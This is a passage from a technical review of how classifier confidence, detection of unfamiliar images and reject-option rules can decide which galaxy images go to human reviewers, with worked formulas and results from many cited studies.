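The test combines all the galaxies, so overconfidence about some could cancel out underconfidence about others. It also measures only calibration, so dropout may have made the predicted ranges more realistic without making mistakes easier to pick out. On ImageNet, Galil and colleagues found that entropy computed from 30 dropout passes was consistently worse than the ordinary softmax probability at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

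The astronomers did publish one result that bears on ranking. For the most confident 8% or so of the bar predictions, the network's answer always matched the volunteers' majority. This is encouraging, but 8% of 2,500 is only about 200 galaxies, so the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%. And a project that accepted the network's answers for only that 8% would leave nearly all the work to volunteers.

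Galaxy Zoo's test uses the actual votes, while the usual calibration error needs a single correct label for each image. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) identifies ambiguous labels as a separate source of calibration error. Suppose 70% of volunteers would call each of 100 galaxies smooth, and a network correctly predicts 0.70 for all of them. If the tester counts the majority answer as correct, "smooth" is right 100 times out of 100, and the network seems underconfident by 0.30.

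### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were usually well calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this was no longer true. They compared an old design with 5 layers and a newer one with 110 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The new network was more accurate, but its average confidence far exceeded its accuracy.

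Their explanation is that training rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability, so a network that already classifies nearly all the training images correctly can still be rewarded for making its probabilities more extreme. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities for those images got worse. Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, as did networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, although the researchers did not claim to have proved the cause.

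They recommended a simple correction called temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by the same number T before applying softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

The tester chooses the T that gives the correct labels of some held-out images the highest probability. A value above 1 lowers the confidence. For the galaxy with scores of 2, 1 and 0 in the previous section, T = 2 would reduce the probability of "smooth" from 0.67 to 0.51. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

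Temperature scaling can change the order of images ranked by top probability, but only when there are three or more possible answers. Suppose galaxy D has scores of 2, 1 and −5, and galaxy E has scores of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. At T = 1, D's top probability is 0.73 and E's is 0.69. At T = 0.5, they are 0.88 and 0.91, so E ranks higher. Lowering the temperature reduces the probability of the other answers relative to the top one, and the reduction is larger for answers with lower scores. D's main alternative is 1 point below its top score, while both of E's are 1.5 points below, so E's top probability rises more.

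The measured effect of temperature scaling on ranking varies between studies. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers, which choose among 1,000 categories, and found that temperature scaling improved the ranking for most of them, mainly when T was below 1. Classifiers that needed a T above 1, the correction for overconfidence, tended to rank slightly worse afterwards. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left the shortfall from perfect ranking almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall the most. Galaxy Zoo's main questions have only two or three common answers, so temperature scaling should have little effect on which galaxies go to volunteers.

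### Newer image models

Large networks are not always overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined newer types, including vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another. Many were better calibrated than older networks, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites this work as evidence that a network's structure matters more than its size. Galil and colleagues found almost no correlation between calibration error and either accuracy or size across their 523 classifiers. Within a single family, the correlation was often strong, but it was positive in some families and negative in others.

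More recent networks can have the opposite problem. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer networks were systematically underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer, which made ConvNeXt the better calibrated of the two.

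These results did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin. Convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns, were better calibrated than transformers on all four, regardless of generation. Temperature scaling worked about as well on the skin photographs as it had on ImageNet, but less well on the other three. Calibration results from everyday photographs are therefore weak evidence about galaxies, and calibration can also fail when the images change.

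Ranking also varies widely between networks. The best classifier that Galil and colleagues tested, a vision transformer, reached 95% accuracy at 80% coverage and 99% at 47%. Training a network to imitate another network's predictions improved both ranking and calibration more than the other training methods they compared.

Some poor rankings are easy to repair. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, studied 84 ImageNet classifiers, including EfficientNet-V2-XL. At low coverage, its error rate went up as the threshold rose, which means that its surest answers were wrong more often than slightly less sure ones. They replaced the softmax probability with

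max_j (z_j − μ) / ‖z − μ‖_p,

where μ is the average of the scores and ‖z − μ‖_p = (Σ_j |z_j − μ|^p)^(1/p) measures their overall size. For scores of 2, 1 and 0 and p = 2, this gives 1/√2, or 0.71. Doubling the three scores raises the softmax probability, but this measure stays at 0.71. It depends only on the pattern of the scores, so it can put the images in a different order.

Before the correction, EfficientNet-V2-XL could not get below a 5% error rate at any coverage. With p tuned on some labelled images, it could reach 2% at 55.3% coverage, though the network and its answers were unchanged. Among classifiers given the same correction, performance at deferral depended almost entirely on accuracy. A project whose score ranks images poorly should try other ways of computing the score before training a new network.

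Rabanser and Papernot describe a way to check whether a confidence score could be better. The tester trains a second program to predict whether the classifier's answer to each image is right. If the second program predicts this better than the confidence score does, the score leaves out some available information about mistakes.

### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models take an image and a question and write an answer in words. They do not choose from a fixed list of categories, so researchers have to get a confidence score in some other way.

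One source is the probabilities that the model computes as it writes. A language model produces text one token at a time (a word, part of a word or a digit) and gives every possible next token a probability. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model write its confidence as a decimal, and takes the probability P(d) of each digit d after "0.":

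c = Σ_d P(d) (d/10 + 0.05).

If the digit 8 has a probability of 0.6 and 9 has 0.4, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.89. On reasoning problems without images, this score had an AUROC of 0.84, which rose to 0.88 after extra training. But outside users can't see the token probabilities of many commercial models.

A tester can also ask the model to state how confident it is, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to state one confidence for what it saw in the image and another for its reasoning. It combines them with the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is closer to the lower of the two. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, while their ordinary average is 0.6.

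Such statements may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varies parts of a model's written reasoning and measures how much its stated confidence changes. The model's confidence in what it saw barely changed in about 64% to 73% of cases for an ordinary model, and in 70% to 79% for one trained with *VL-Calibration*. The training did not make stated confidence depend more closely on the reasoning, and may have made it depend less.

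Another way to test these models is to ask questions that cannot be answered from the image and see whether they decline. The test also needs answerable questions, because otherwise a model could do well by declining everything. *Dr. No* (2026) describes MM-UPD, a test that pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable one. For a picture of a spiral galaxy, the answerable question might include "spiral" among the options and the unanswerable one might leave it out. The model gets credit for "dual accuracy" only if it answers the first correctly and declines the second. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) uses MoHoBench, which has open-ended questions and also checks whether the model's reason for declining makes sense.

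*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested three models from 2025 on 2,079 questions. About half were ordinary questions altered to make them unanswerable, for instance by masking part of an image or asking about something it did not show. The table gives the results for 553 exam questions in science, engineering and medicine. In the ordinary condition, the models were free to decline, and in the other, the instructions also described the consequences of a wrong answer.

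| Model | Declined unanswerable, ordinary | Answered others correctly, ordinary | Declined unanswerable, with warning | Answered others correctly, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 60.7% | 41.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 68.3% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 4.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% | 47.3% |

With the warning, the models declined many more of the unanswerable questions and gave only slightly fewer correct answers, so they could distinguish many of the unanswerable questions they had been answering from answerable ones. But all three still answered most of the unanswerable questions. Newer models may do better.

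The researchers also compared confidence scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect decisions about when to answer and 0 for chance. Stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 5 scored 0.37 on questions about long documents but only 0.11 on the exam questions, where the model reported high confidence in nearly every answer. Asking the model to estimate the probability that its own answer was correct scored about 0.11 and 0.12 on the two sets of questions. Asking each question ten times and declining if no answer won a majority scored 0.08 on the documents and −0.11 on the exam questions, slightly worse than chance. A model can evidently give the same unfounded answer repeatedly. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same questions they used for the test.

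The best result on the exam questions, 0.33, came from telling the model to consider whether it had enough evidence before answering. It then declined 63% of the unanswerable questions and got 64% of the answerable ones right. Adding a second copy of the model to check the answers raised the share of unanswerable questions declined to as much as 92%, but the share of answerable questions it got right fell to 39%. In a system with human review, a similar trade-off would send people many images that the model could have handled.

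How often a model declined also depended on what was wrong with the question. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5% of the exam questions that asked for something the image could not provide. It declined 43.3% when the image was blurred, darkened or obscured, and 26.2% when part of it was masked or cropped away. Damaged images are the more likely problem in a galaxy survey, because the question stays the same while the quality of the picture varies.

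## Catching images unlike the training data

Researchers normally test confidence scores on images similar to the training data, but telescopes also record other things. Light reflecting inside Euclid, a European space telescope, produces artefacts called "ghosts". A ghost is not a galaxy, but a network whose only answers are "smooth" and "features or disk" still has to divide a total probability of 1 between them.

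The network can give its answer a high probability even when the image is unlike the training data. Its last layer computes each answer's score as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that earlier layers calculate from the image. If the score for "smooth" is 2 points higher than the score for "features or disk", the probability of "smooth" is 0.88. Doubling every feature would double the difference to 4 points and raise the probability to 0.98, and doubling them again would raise it to 0.9997. An artefact with stronger features than any galaxy in the training set can therefore get a higher probability than any of those galaxies. Training does not prevent this, because it only corrects the network's answers on training images.

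One remedy is to include separate answers for known problems. Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, retrained Zoobot on volunteers' answers about Euclid images and identified eight categories of problem image, including ghosts, stars and bright spikes of diffracted light. *Euclid* (2026), a study of galaxies in clusters, used Zoobot's predicted vote fraction for "problem" to remove 2,622 likely artefacts. But the 2025 catalogue had too few artefacts to measure reliably how well Zoobot predicts these answers, and a new kind of artefact would have no category.

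### Scores and distances

The simplest detector flags images whose highest softmax probability is low. It can catch an image that falls between two categories, but it misses a ghost image that the classifier labels "smooth" with a probability of 0.9997.

The energy score also uses the total size of the scores, which softmax discards:

E = −log Σ_j exp(z_j).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.41. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same softmax probabilities, but an energy of 7.59. A high energy means that no answer has a high score, so the image may be unfamiliar. An artefact that produces a high score for one answer would have a low energy, so this check would miss it.

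Another approach compares the image's internal features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance from category c is the square root of

d_c² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

where h is the list of features for the new image, μ_c is the average list for the category, and Σ records how much the features vary and which of them vary together. A difference of 0.5 counts as five standard deviations for a feature that normally varies by 0.1, but only half a standard deviation for one that varies by 1. The detector flags images that are far from every category. The nearest-neighbour version measures the distance to the closest training images instead of to an average. Both have a weakness: the network learned its features in order to separate the known categories, so it may ignore whatever is strange about a new object.

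In *Galaxy Morphology Classification*, Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) tested a distance method on Galaxy Zoo's DECaLS images. They trained networks on nine galaxy shapes and left out mergers, irregular galaxies and two other groups. An ordinary softmax network classified the nine shapes with 97.5% accuracy and a calibration error of only 0.0095. Despite this good calibration, its entropy values for the omitted galaxies overlapped widely with those for the familiar ones, so entropy did not separate the two groups well.

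The astronomers then trained a network that calculates its probabilities from the distance to a learned point for each category. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar galaxies, it rejected nearly 90% more of the unfamiliar galaxies than the softmax network did. This is a relative increase, so the softmax network rejected little more than half of them at most. The astronomers also chose the zoom of each image partly by the galaxy's class, which is unknown for a new galaxy, so the method may do less well in a real survey.

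### Density and reconstruction methods

A density model learns what the training images look like without using their categories. It gives any image a likelihood, which should be high for images like those in training and low for others. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained three types of density model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

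*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) attributes the failure to simplicity, because the models give simple images the highest likelihoods and complex images the lowest, even when the simple images have nothing to do with the training data. A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, but it almost never occurs because there are so many more mixed sequences. A nearly blank patch of sky could likewise get a higher likelihood than a detailed spiral galaxy. The researchers corrected the likelihood for an estimate of each image's complexity, and their detector performed about as well as the best detectors of the time, or better.

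Reconstruction methods train a network to rebuild an image from a compressed or noisy version. The detector flags an image if the rebuilt version differs a lot from the original. Simple images are a problem for these methods too, since they can be easy to rebuild even if they are unfamiliar.

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares these methods by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one. On one pair of image sets, CIFAR-10 and house numbers, a reconstruction method scored 0.39, worse than chance, and needed 350 passes through the network. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.83 in one pass, using features from DINOv2, a network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. Over nine pairs of image sets, the reconstruction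 method averaged 0.74 and Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.98.

### New objects and new telescopes

An image can be unfamiliar because it shows a new kind of object or a familiar kind under new conditions. For image classification, *OpenOOD* (2022) uses the term "out-of-distribution" only for new categories. If a network has no category for mergers, any label it gives a merger is wrong. But a spiral galaxy seen through another telescope still fits one of the network's categories, so the network may classify it correctly.

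Most detectors can respond both to new kinds of object and to changes in how an image was taken. Blurred spiral arms can lower the softmax probability or raise the energy, even for a familiar kind of galaxy. A new camera can also change the internal features and increase the distance from the training images. Because density and reconstruction methods work directly from pixels, they should be especially sensitive to noise and blur, and perhaps less sensitive to two ordinary-looking galaxies colliding. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) therefore includes a "full-spectrum" test, with some altered images of familiar categories that the detector should still accept.

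When a project moves to a new telescope, all its new images differ from the training data. A detector might flag most of them, far more than volunteers could review, so the team needs to know how much the classifier's accuracy falls and how many new labels would restore it.

In *Transfer learning for galaxy morphology from one survey to another* (2018), networks trained on the Sloan survey were about 90% accurate on images from the Dark Energy Survey. Further training on 300 to 500 galaxies from the new survey raised accuracy above 95%. The galaxies were at similar distances in both surveys, and the study did not account for large differences in depth. The network in *DeepShadows* (2020), which separates faint galaxies from artefacts, was 92.0% accurate on the survey it was trained on and 82.1% accurate on another. Retraining on a small sample raised its accuracy on the other survey to 87.6%.

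The loss of accuracy can be much larger. In *DeepAstroUDA* (2023), a network with ten categories was 77% accurate on the Sloan survey but only 43% accurate on DECaLS. Domain adaptation, which trains a network to produce similar features for both surveys, raised the DECaLS figure to 79%. *DeepAdversaries* (2021) points out that such methods can work even if one set of images has no labels. But a project still needs some labels from the new survey to check whether the adaptation worked.

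### Results on easy and hard images

Benchmarks usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then report the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) describes a common division of test sets into "near" and "far" by how closely their contents resemble the known categories.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually hard test built from mistakes in ImageNet. Other researchers had relabelled all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 categories. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined these and kept 655 that clearly showed something else. One is a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. The 655 images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot pick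 them out by differences in their source.

The researchers tried 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers. The table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier, with the best detector for each test.

| Unfamiliar images | Number of images | Accepted as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

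All four figures are somewhat optimistic, because a project would not know in advance which of the 21 detectors to use. The last row is also a deliberately difficult case. Its images had already misled people, and over half show a close relative of a known category, such as another breed of dog. In a galaxy survey, a satellite trail is probably more like the images in the first row, and a rare variety of spiral more like those in the last.

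Even a good detector flags mostly familiar images if unfamiliar ones are rare. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 images are unfamiliar. A detector that misses 16.9% of them catches 831, but if it also flags 5% of the 99,000 familiar images, that adds 4,950, so about 86% of the flagged images are familiar. A detector that misses 65% of the unfamiliar images and flags the same share of familiar ones catches 350, while reviewing the same number of images at random would find about 53.

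Larger pretrained models helped only a little with the hard test. DINOv3, which has 6.7 billion parameters, accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 80.2% for ResNet50, which has 26 million. Models such as CLIP and SigLIP learn from pictures and text together, so they can measure how well an image matches a category's name. Without any extra information, eight such models accepted between 71.8% and 87.0% of the unfamiliar images.

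These models did better when the researchers added names of things outside the known categories. The score is then

s = Σ_known a / (Σ_known a + Σ_other a),

where a measures how closely the image matches a name. A low s means that names outside the known categories account for most of the match. For the larger of the two SigLIP models, a list of dictionary words reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 71.8% to 68.9%. A list of close relatives of each category, written by a language model, reduced it to 51.3%. With the correct names of the objects in the test, it fell to 6.0%. Nobody could use that last list in practice, but it shows that the model's features can separate most of these images once it has the right names.

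These results may not apply to galaxies. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three CLIP-based detectors on industrial images of almonds and found that CLIP did poorly at classification and detection. The researchers concluded that such models are unreliable for specialised images unlike those they trained on. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) compared softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors on several specialised collections. Their AUROCs were 0.66–0.67 for food and 0.88–0.90 for satellite images. The type of image made far more difference than the detector, so a project needs to test detectors on its own images.

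### Confidence on degraded images

A classifier that is well calibrated on clear images may not be well calibrated on blurred or noisy ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) compared methods on data that differed more and more from the training set. Every method's accuracy and uncertainty scores got worse, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually mean good calibration on the altered data.

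Temperature scaling worked well for ordinary images and small changes, but methods that estimate model uncertainty worked much better as the changes grew. This is probably because the temperature is fixed in advance, while the predictions of an ensemble's networks can differ more as the images get worse. Ensembles performed best on most measures. Dropout in only the last layer underestimated uncertainty compared with dropout throughout the network. These results support Galaxy Zoo's choice to train several networks for its DECaLS catalogue, although even ensembles left a lot of room for improvement.

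*Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (2021) disputes part of this interpretation. Some calibration error is expected when a model is unsure which of several predictions is right. The study therefore used the model's own predictions to calculate a range of plausible calibration errors, then checked whether the actual error fell within it. On degraded photographs, ensembles and dropout passed more of these checks than the rise in calibration error would suggest. A rising error therefore does not prove that a model underestimates its uncertainty, although it is still a problem for a project that relies on a fixed threshold.

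### What no detector can guarantee

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in some settings no method can learn to detect unfamiliar images reliably. The simplest case is overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images can look the same. If the same faint smudge could be a distant galaxy or an artefact, any rule for such smudges will sometimes be wrong.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap. A detector has only a finite number of examples for learning where the familiar images end, so wherever it puts the boundary, some unfamiliar images could lie on the accepted side. In some cases, no single number of examples is enough for every kind of unfamiliar image, but there is a sufficient number for each particular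 kind. In others, even this weaker guarantee is impossible.

Detectors may still be useful despite these results. Fang notes that some conditions behind the impossibility proofs may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which detection can be learned. But a project has to make some assumption about what unfamiliar images look like, and a detector can miss images that don't fit that assumption.

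### Random audits

A random audit does not need such an assumption. People check a random sample of the images that the machine classified without human review. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of finding none in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If people check 300 sampled images and find no serious errors, the project can be fairly sure that the rate is below 1%.

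The sample used to test a machine has to come from the images it classifies. For Euclid, Walmsley and colleagues tested Zoobot by collecting 25 answers on each of 3,500 galaxies, chosen at random from a brighter or more extended selection. The catalogue also includes 184,395 fainter, smaller galaxies that volunteers had not seen. Experts looked at some of these and thought that Zoobot worked about as well on them, but Walmsley and colleagues make no claim about its performance there. Showing volunteers a random 400 of the fainter galaxies would be an easy first test. If Zoobot matched the majority answer on 90% of them, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points.

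People also make mistakes in audits. Experts in the ImageNet relabelling marked 474 images as belonging to none of the categories. Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed this for only 205 of them. Another 197 contained an object from one of the categories, and the other 72 were too ambiguous to settle.

### Searching for rare objects

A random audit is a poor way to find very rare objects. If one image in 100,000 shows something new, a random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including such an image. Astronomers instead rank images by how unusual they are and inspect the top of the list.

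*Astronomaly* (2020) applied this method to 61,578 Galaxy Zoo galaxies. The program first uses an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that divide the data at random. Unusual objects tend to end up alone after fewer divisions, which gives them a high anomaly score. Some artefacts also scored highly, so a person rated a few objects by how interesting they were, and the program learned to move irrelevant ones down the list. The 924 galaxies that volunteers were very likely to call "odd" counted as anomalies in the test. Human feedback improved the ranking most near the top.

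The best search program depends on the data. *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks* (Sreejith and Nichol, 2026) compares Astronomaly with two alternatives, PineForest and Protege. In PineForest, a person labels each object as an anomaly or not, and the program then replaces the trees that are worst at separating anomalies from regular objects. Protege predicts how interesting each object will be and also selects some objects for which its predictions are uncertain. The table shows how many objects of interest each program found in the first 100 inspected.

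| Program | Variable stars, from brightness over time | Merging or disturbed galaxies, from Euclid images |
|---|---|---|
| Protege | 83 | 19 |
| PineForest | 78 | 70 |
| Astronomaly | 38 | 29 |

A search of 10,000 Euclid images using PineForest and Protege together then found 799 unusual objects, including 202 ring galaxies and 29 known or possible gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends light from more distant galaxies).

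Such searches can also cover entire archives. O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, began with three images of edge-on disks of gas and dust around young stars. They trained a network, labelled some of its highest-ranked images and retrained it, repeating these steps until they had 375 anomalies and 1,025 ordinary images. The network then took two and a half days to rank 99.6 million images from the Hubble Space Telescope.

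The astronomers inspected the 5,000 top-ranked images, which contained 1,339 separate objects after they removed duplicates. About half were merging galaxies, 163 were ordinary galaxies, and 43 had shapes that fitted no known class. They found no new examples of the disks they had started with. The scores were not calibrated, so the astronomers used them only to rank the images. Because they inspected only the top of the list, they could not tell how many unusual objects the network had ranked lower.

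## Deciding which images to hand over

A project can use confidence scores and detectors for unfamiliar images to rank its images from most to least doubtful. It then has to decide how far down the list people should check. That depends on how serious a mistake would be, how valuable reviewers' time is and how often people would get the same images wrong.

### Chow's rule

The basic rule comes from early research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to wrong answers, rejections and correct answers, and a later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the best way to trade errors for rejections. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and asking a person costs c. For a given image, let e be the chance that the classifier is wrong. The expected cost of keeping its answer is

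e × 1 + (1 − e) × 0 = e.

If the person never makes mistakes, handing the image over costs c. The project's expected cost is therefore lowest if it hands over every image for which e is greater than c. Confidence is 1 − e, so the confidence threshold is 1 − c. If asking a person costs a fifth as much as a mistake, the project should keep only answers with a confidence above 0.8.

People do make mistakes. If h is the chance that a person gets this image wrong, handing it over costs h + c on average, and the rule becomes

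hand over when e > h + c.

In Galaxy Zoo, many volunteers look at each image, so c would be the total cost of their answers and h the error rate of their combined answer.

Suppose that h is 0.05 and c is 0.02, so that avoiding one mistake is worth 50 reviews. The project should hand over images with an error chance above 0.07, so the confidence threshold is 0.93. But if people get 30% of these particular images wrong, h + c is 0.32 and the threshold falls to 0.68.

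Suppose a classifier labels an image with a confidence of 0.80. Keeping its answer has an expected loss of 0.20. If the project assumes a human error rate of 5%, the expected loss from handing the image over appears to be 0.07, including 0.02 for the review itself. But if humans mislabel 30% of such images, the expected loss is 0.32, and the human answer is less reliable than the classifier's.

Average human accuracy is therefore the wrong figure to use, because it includes all the easy images that the classifier would keep. The rule needs the human error rate on images like the one in question. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this by letting the cost of rejection vary from image to image. When a question has only two possible answers, e cannot exceed 0.5 for the more probable one, so handing over the image is never worthwhile if h + c is 0.5 or more. This could easily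 be true of a galaxy that divides volunteers almost evenly.

Some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose astronomers are looking for gravitational lenses and assign a penalty of 10 to a missed lens, 1 to a false alarm, and 0.2 to a review. Assume the reviewer is always right. If the probability of a lens is p, the average penalty is 10p for answering "no lens" and 1 − p for answering "lens". Review has the lowest average penalty when p is between 0.02 and 0.8. The project can therefore accept "lens" at 80% confidence but needs 98% for "no lens".

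Chow's rule relies on accurate probabilities. If they are exact, the error rate can be calculated from the share of images rejected at each threshold, without any labels. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inexact, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if a network overstates its confidence in "smooth" by 0.05 but is accurate about "features or disk", thresholds of 0.98 for "smooth" and 0.93 for "features or disk" would require an actual probability of 0.93 for both. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) considers Chow's rule inappropriate whenever the scores are inexact estimates from data, which would include the scores of any neural network.

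However, the probabilities do not have to be right everywhere. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that if the threshold is 0.8, it does not matter whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. They train a network to judge only whether each answer's probability is above the threshold. The drawback is that the threshold is built into the training, so the project would need to retrain the network to change it.

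### Fixing the amount of human work

Many projects find it hard to say how much human effort it is worth to avoid a mistake, such as how many minutes of a volunteer's time should go to preventing one misclassified galaxy. A project can instead fix the number of images people will review and minimise the errors on the rest, or set an acceptable error rate for the images the classifier labels and let it label as many as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. The project hands over the images with the highest chance of error, and if several tie at the threshold, it may have to choose among them at random.

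Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse how to use a fixed review budget for questions with two answers. If the probability of "yes" is p, the classifier's chance of error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. A perfect reviewer removes an expected 0.5 errors from an image at p = 0.5, but only 0.1 from one at p = 0.9, so reviewing the images with p closest to 0.5 removes the most errors. In simulations with 10,000 cases, each additional review eventually brought very little benefit.

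When reviewers make mistakes, the benefit of reviewing an image is the classifier's chance of error minus the reviewer's. If people get 45% of the images at p = 0.5 wrong, each review there removes only 0.05 errors on average. Reviewing an image at p = 0.8 on which people err 5% of the time is better, because it removes 0.15. A project that sends people the images its classifier is least certain about could use many of its reviews on images that nobody can classify.

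If the project always reviews the 200 least certain images out of every 1,000, the workload stays fixed but the error rate can change. A worse telescope would lead to more mistakes among the 800 unreviewed images. If the project instead reviewed every image below a fixed level of certainty, the number of reviews would probably rise, and volunteers might not be able to keep up.

### A ceiling on the machine's errors

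A project can also set a maximum error rate for the images it leaves to the classifier. If it tests different thresholds on labelled images and chooses one with a measured error below the limit, the true error may still be above it, because the measured result could be partly luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method that allows for this.

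The project first collects m labelled images that the network did not train on and sorts them by confidence. The program tries a threshold in the middle of the list, then moves it up or down depending on whether the images above it meet the limit, halving the range each time. For each threshold, it counts the kept images n and the errors among them k, and solves this equation for b:

Σ_{j=0}^{k} [n! / (j! (n − j)!)] b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ / s.

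Here δ is the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails, and s is the number of thresholds the program tries, which is log₂ m rounded up. The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. Any rate above b would make so few errors very unlikely, so b is an upper limit on the true rate. Dividing δ by s corrects for the greater chance of a lucky result when the program tries several thresholds.

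In the earlier example, a classifier made 16 errors on the 800 surest of 1,000 images, a measured rate of 2%. The program tries 10 thresholds, and with δ = 0.001 the upper limit on the true error rate at this threshold is about 4.5%. If the sample were ten times as large, with 160 errors on 8,000 kept images, the limit would be about 2.7%, so a strict guarantee needs many labelled images.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with δ = 0.001. They set the threshold on half of the held-out images and measured the results on the other half.

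| Images | Error limit | Images kept | Measured error on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 48.8% | 4.74% |
| ImageNet | 10% | 65.0% | 9.88% |

All the measured errors were within the limits. On ImageNet, softmax again ranked the answers better than dropout. With 60% of the images kept, the error rate was 10% for softmax and more than 20% for dropout.

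The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the true error rate on kept images is no higher than the limit the program reports. If the confidence score ranks the images badly, that limit can be well above the project's target. The guarantee holds only if the labelled and new images are random samples from the same source, so it does not cover a threshold set on images from the Sloan survey and applied to images from Euclid.

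A classifier can do badly on rare classes even when the guarantee holds, because the guarantee limits only the average error rate across all classes. If a project keeps 10,000 galaxies with an error rate of 1%, and 100 of them are mergers, the 100 errors could include every merger. Geifman and El-Yaniv left separate control of false positives and false negatives for future work.

The ceiling does not cover human mistakes either. The CIFAR-10 network was 93.5% accurate on its own. With a 1% ceiling, it handed over 21.4% of the images, and its error rate on those images must have been about 27%. If people misclassified 30% of these images, the overall error rate would be 7.2%, slightly worse than the 6.5% for the network alone.

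### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the project keeps it, and if it has more than one, a person chooses among them.

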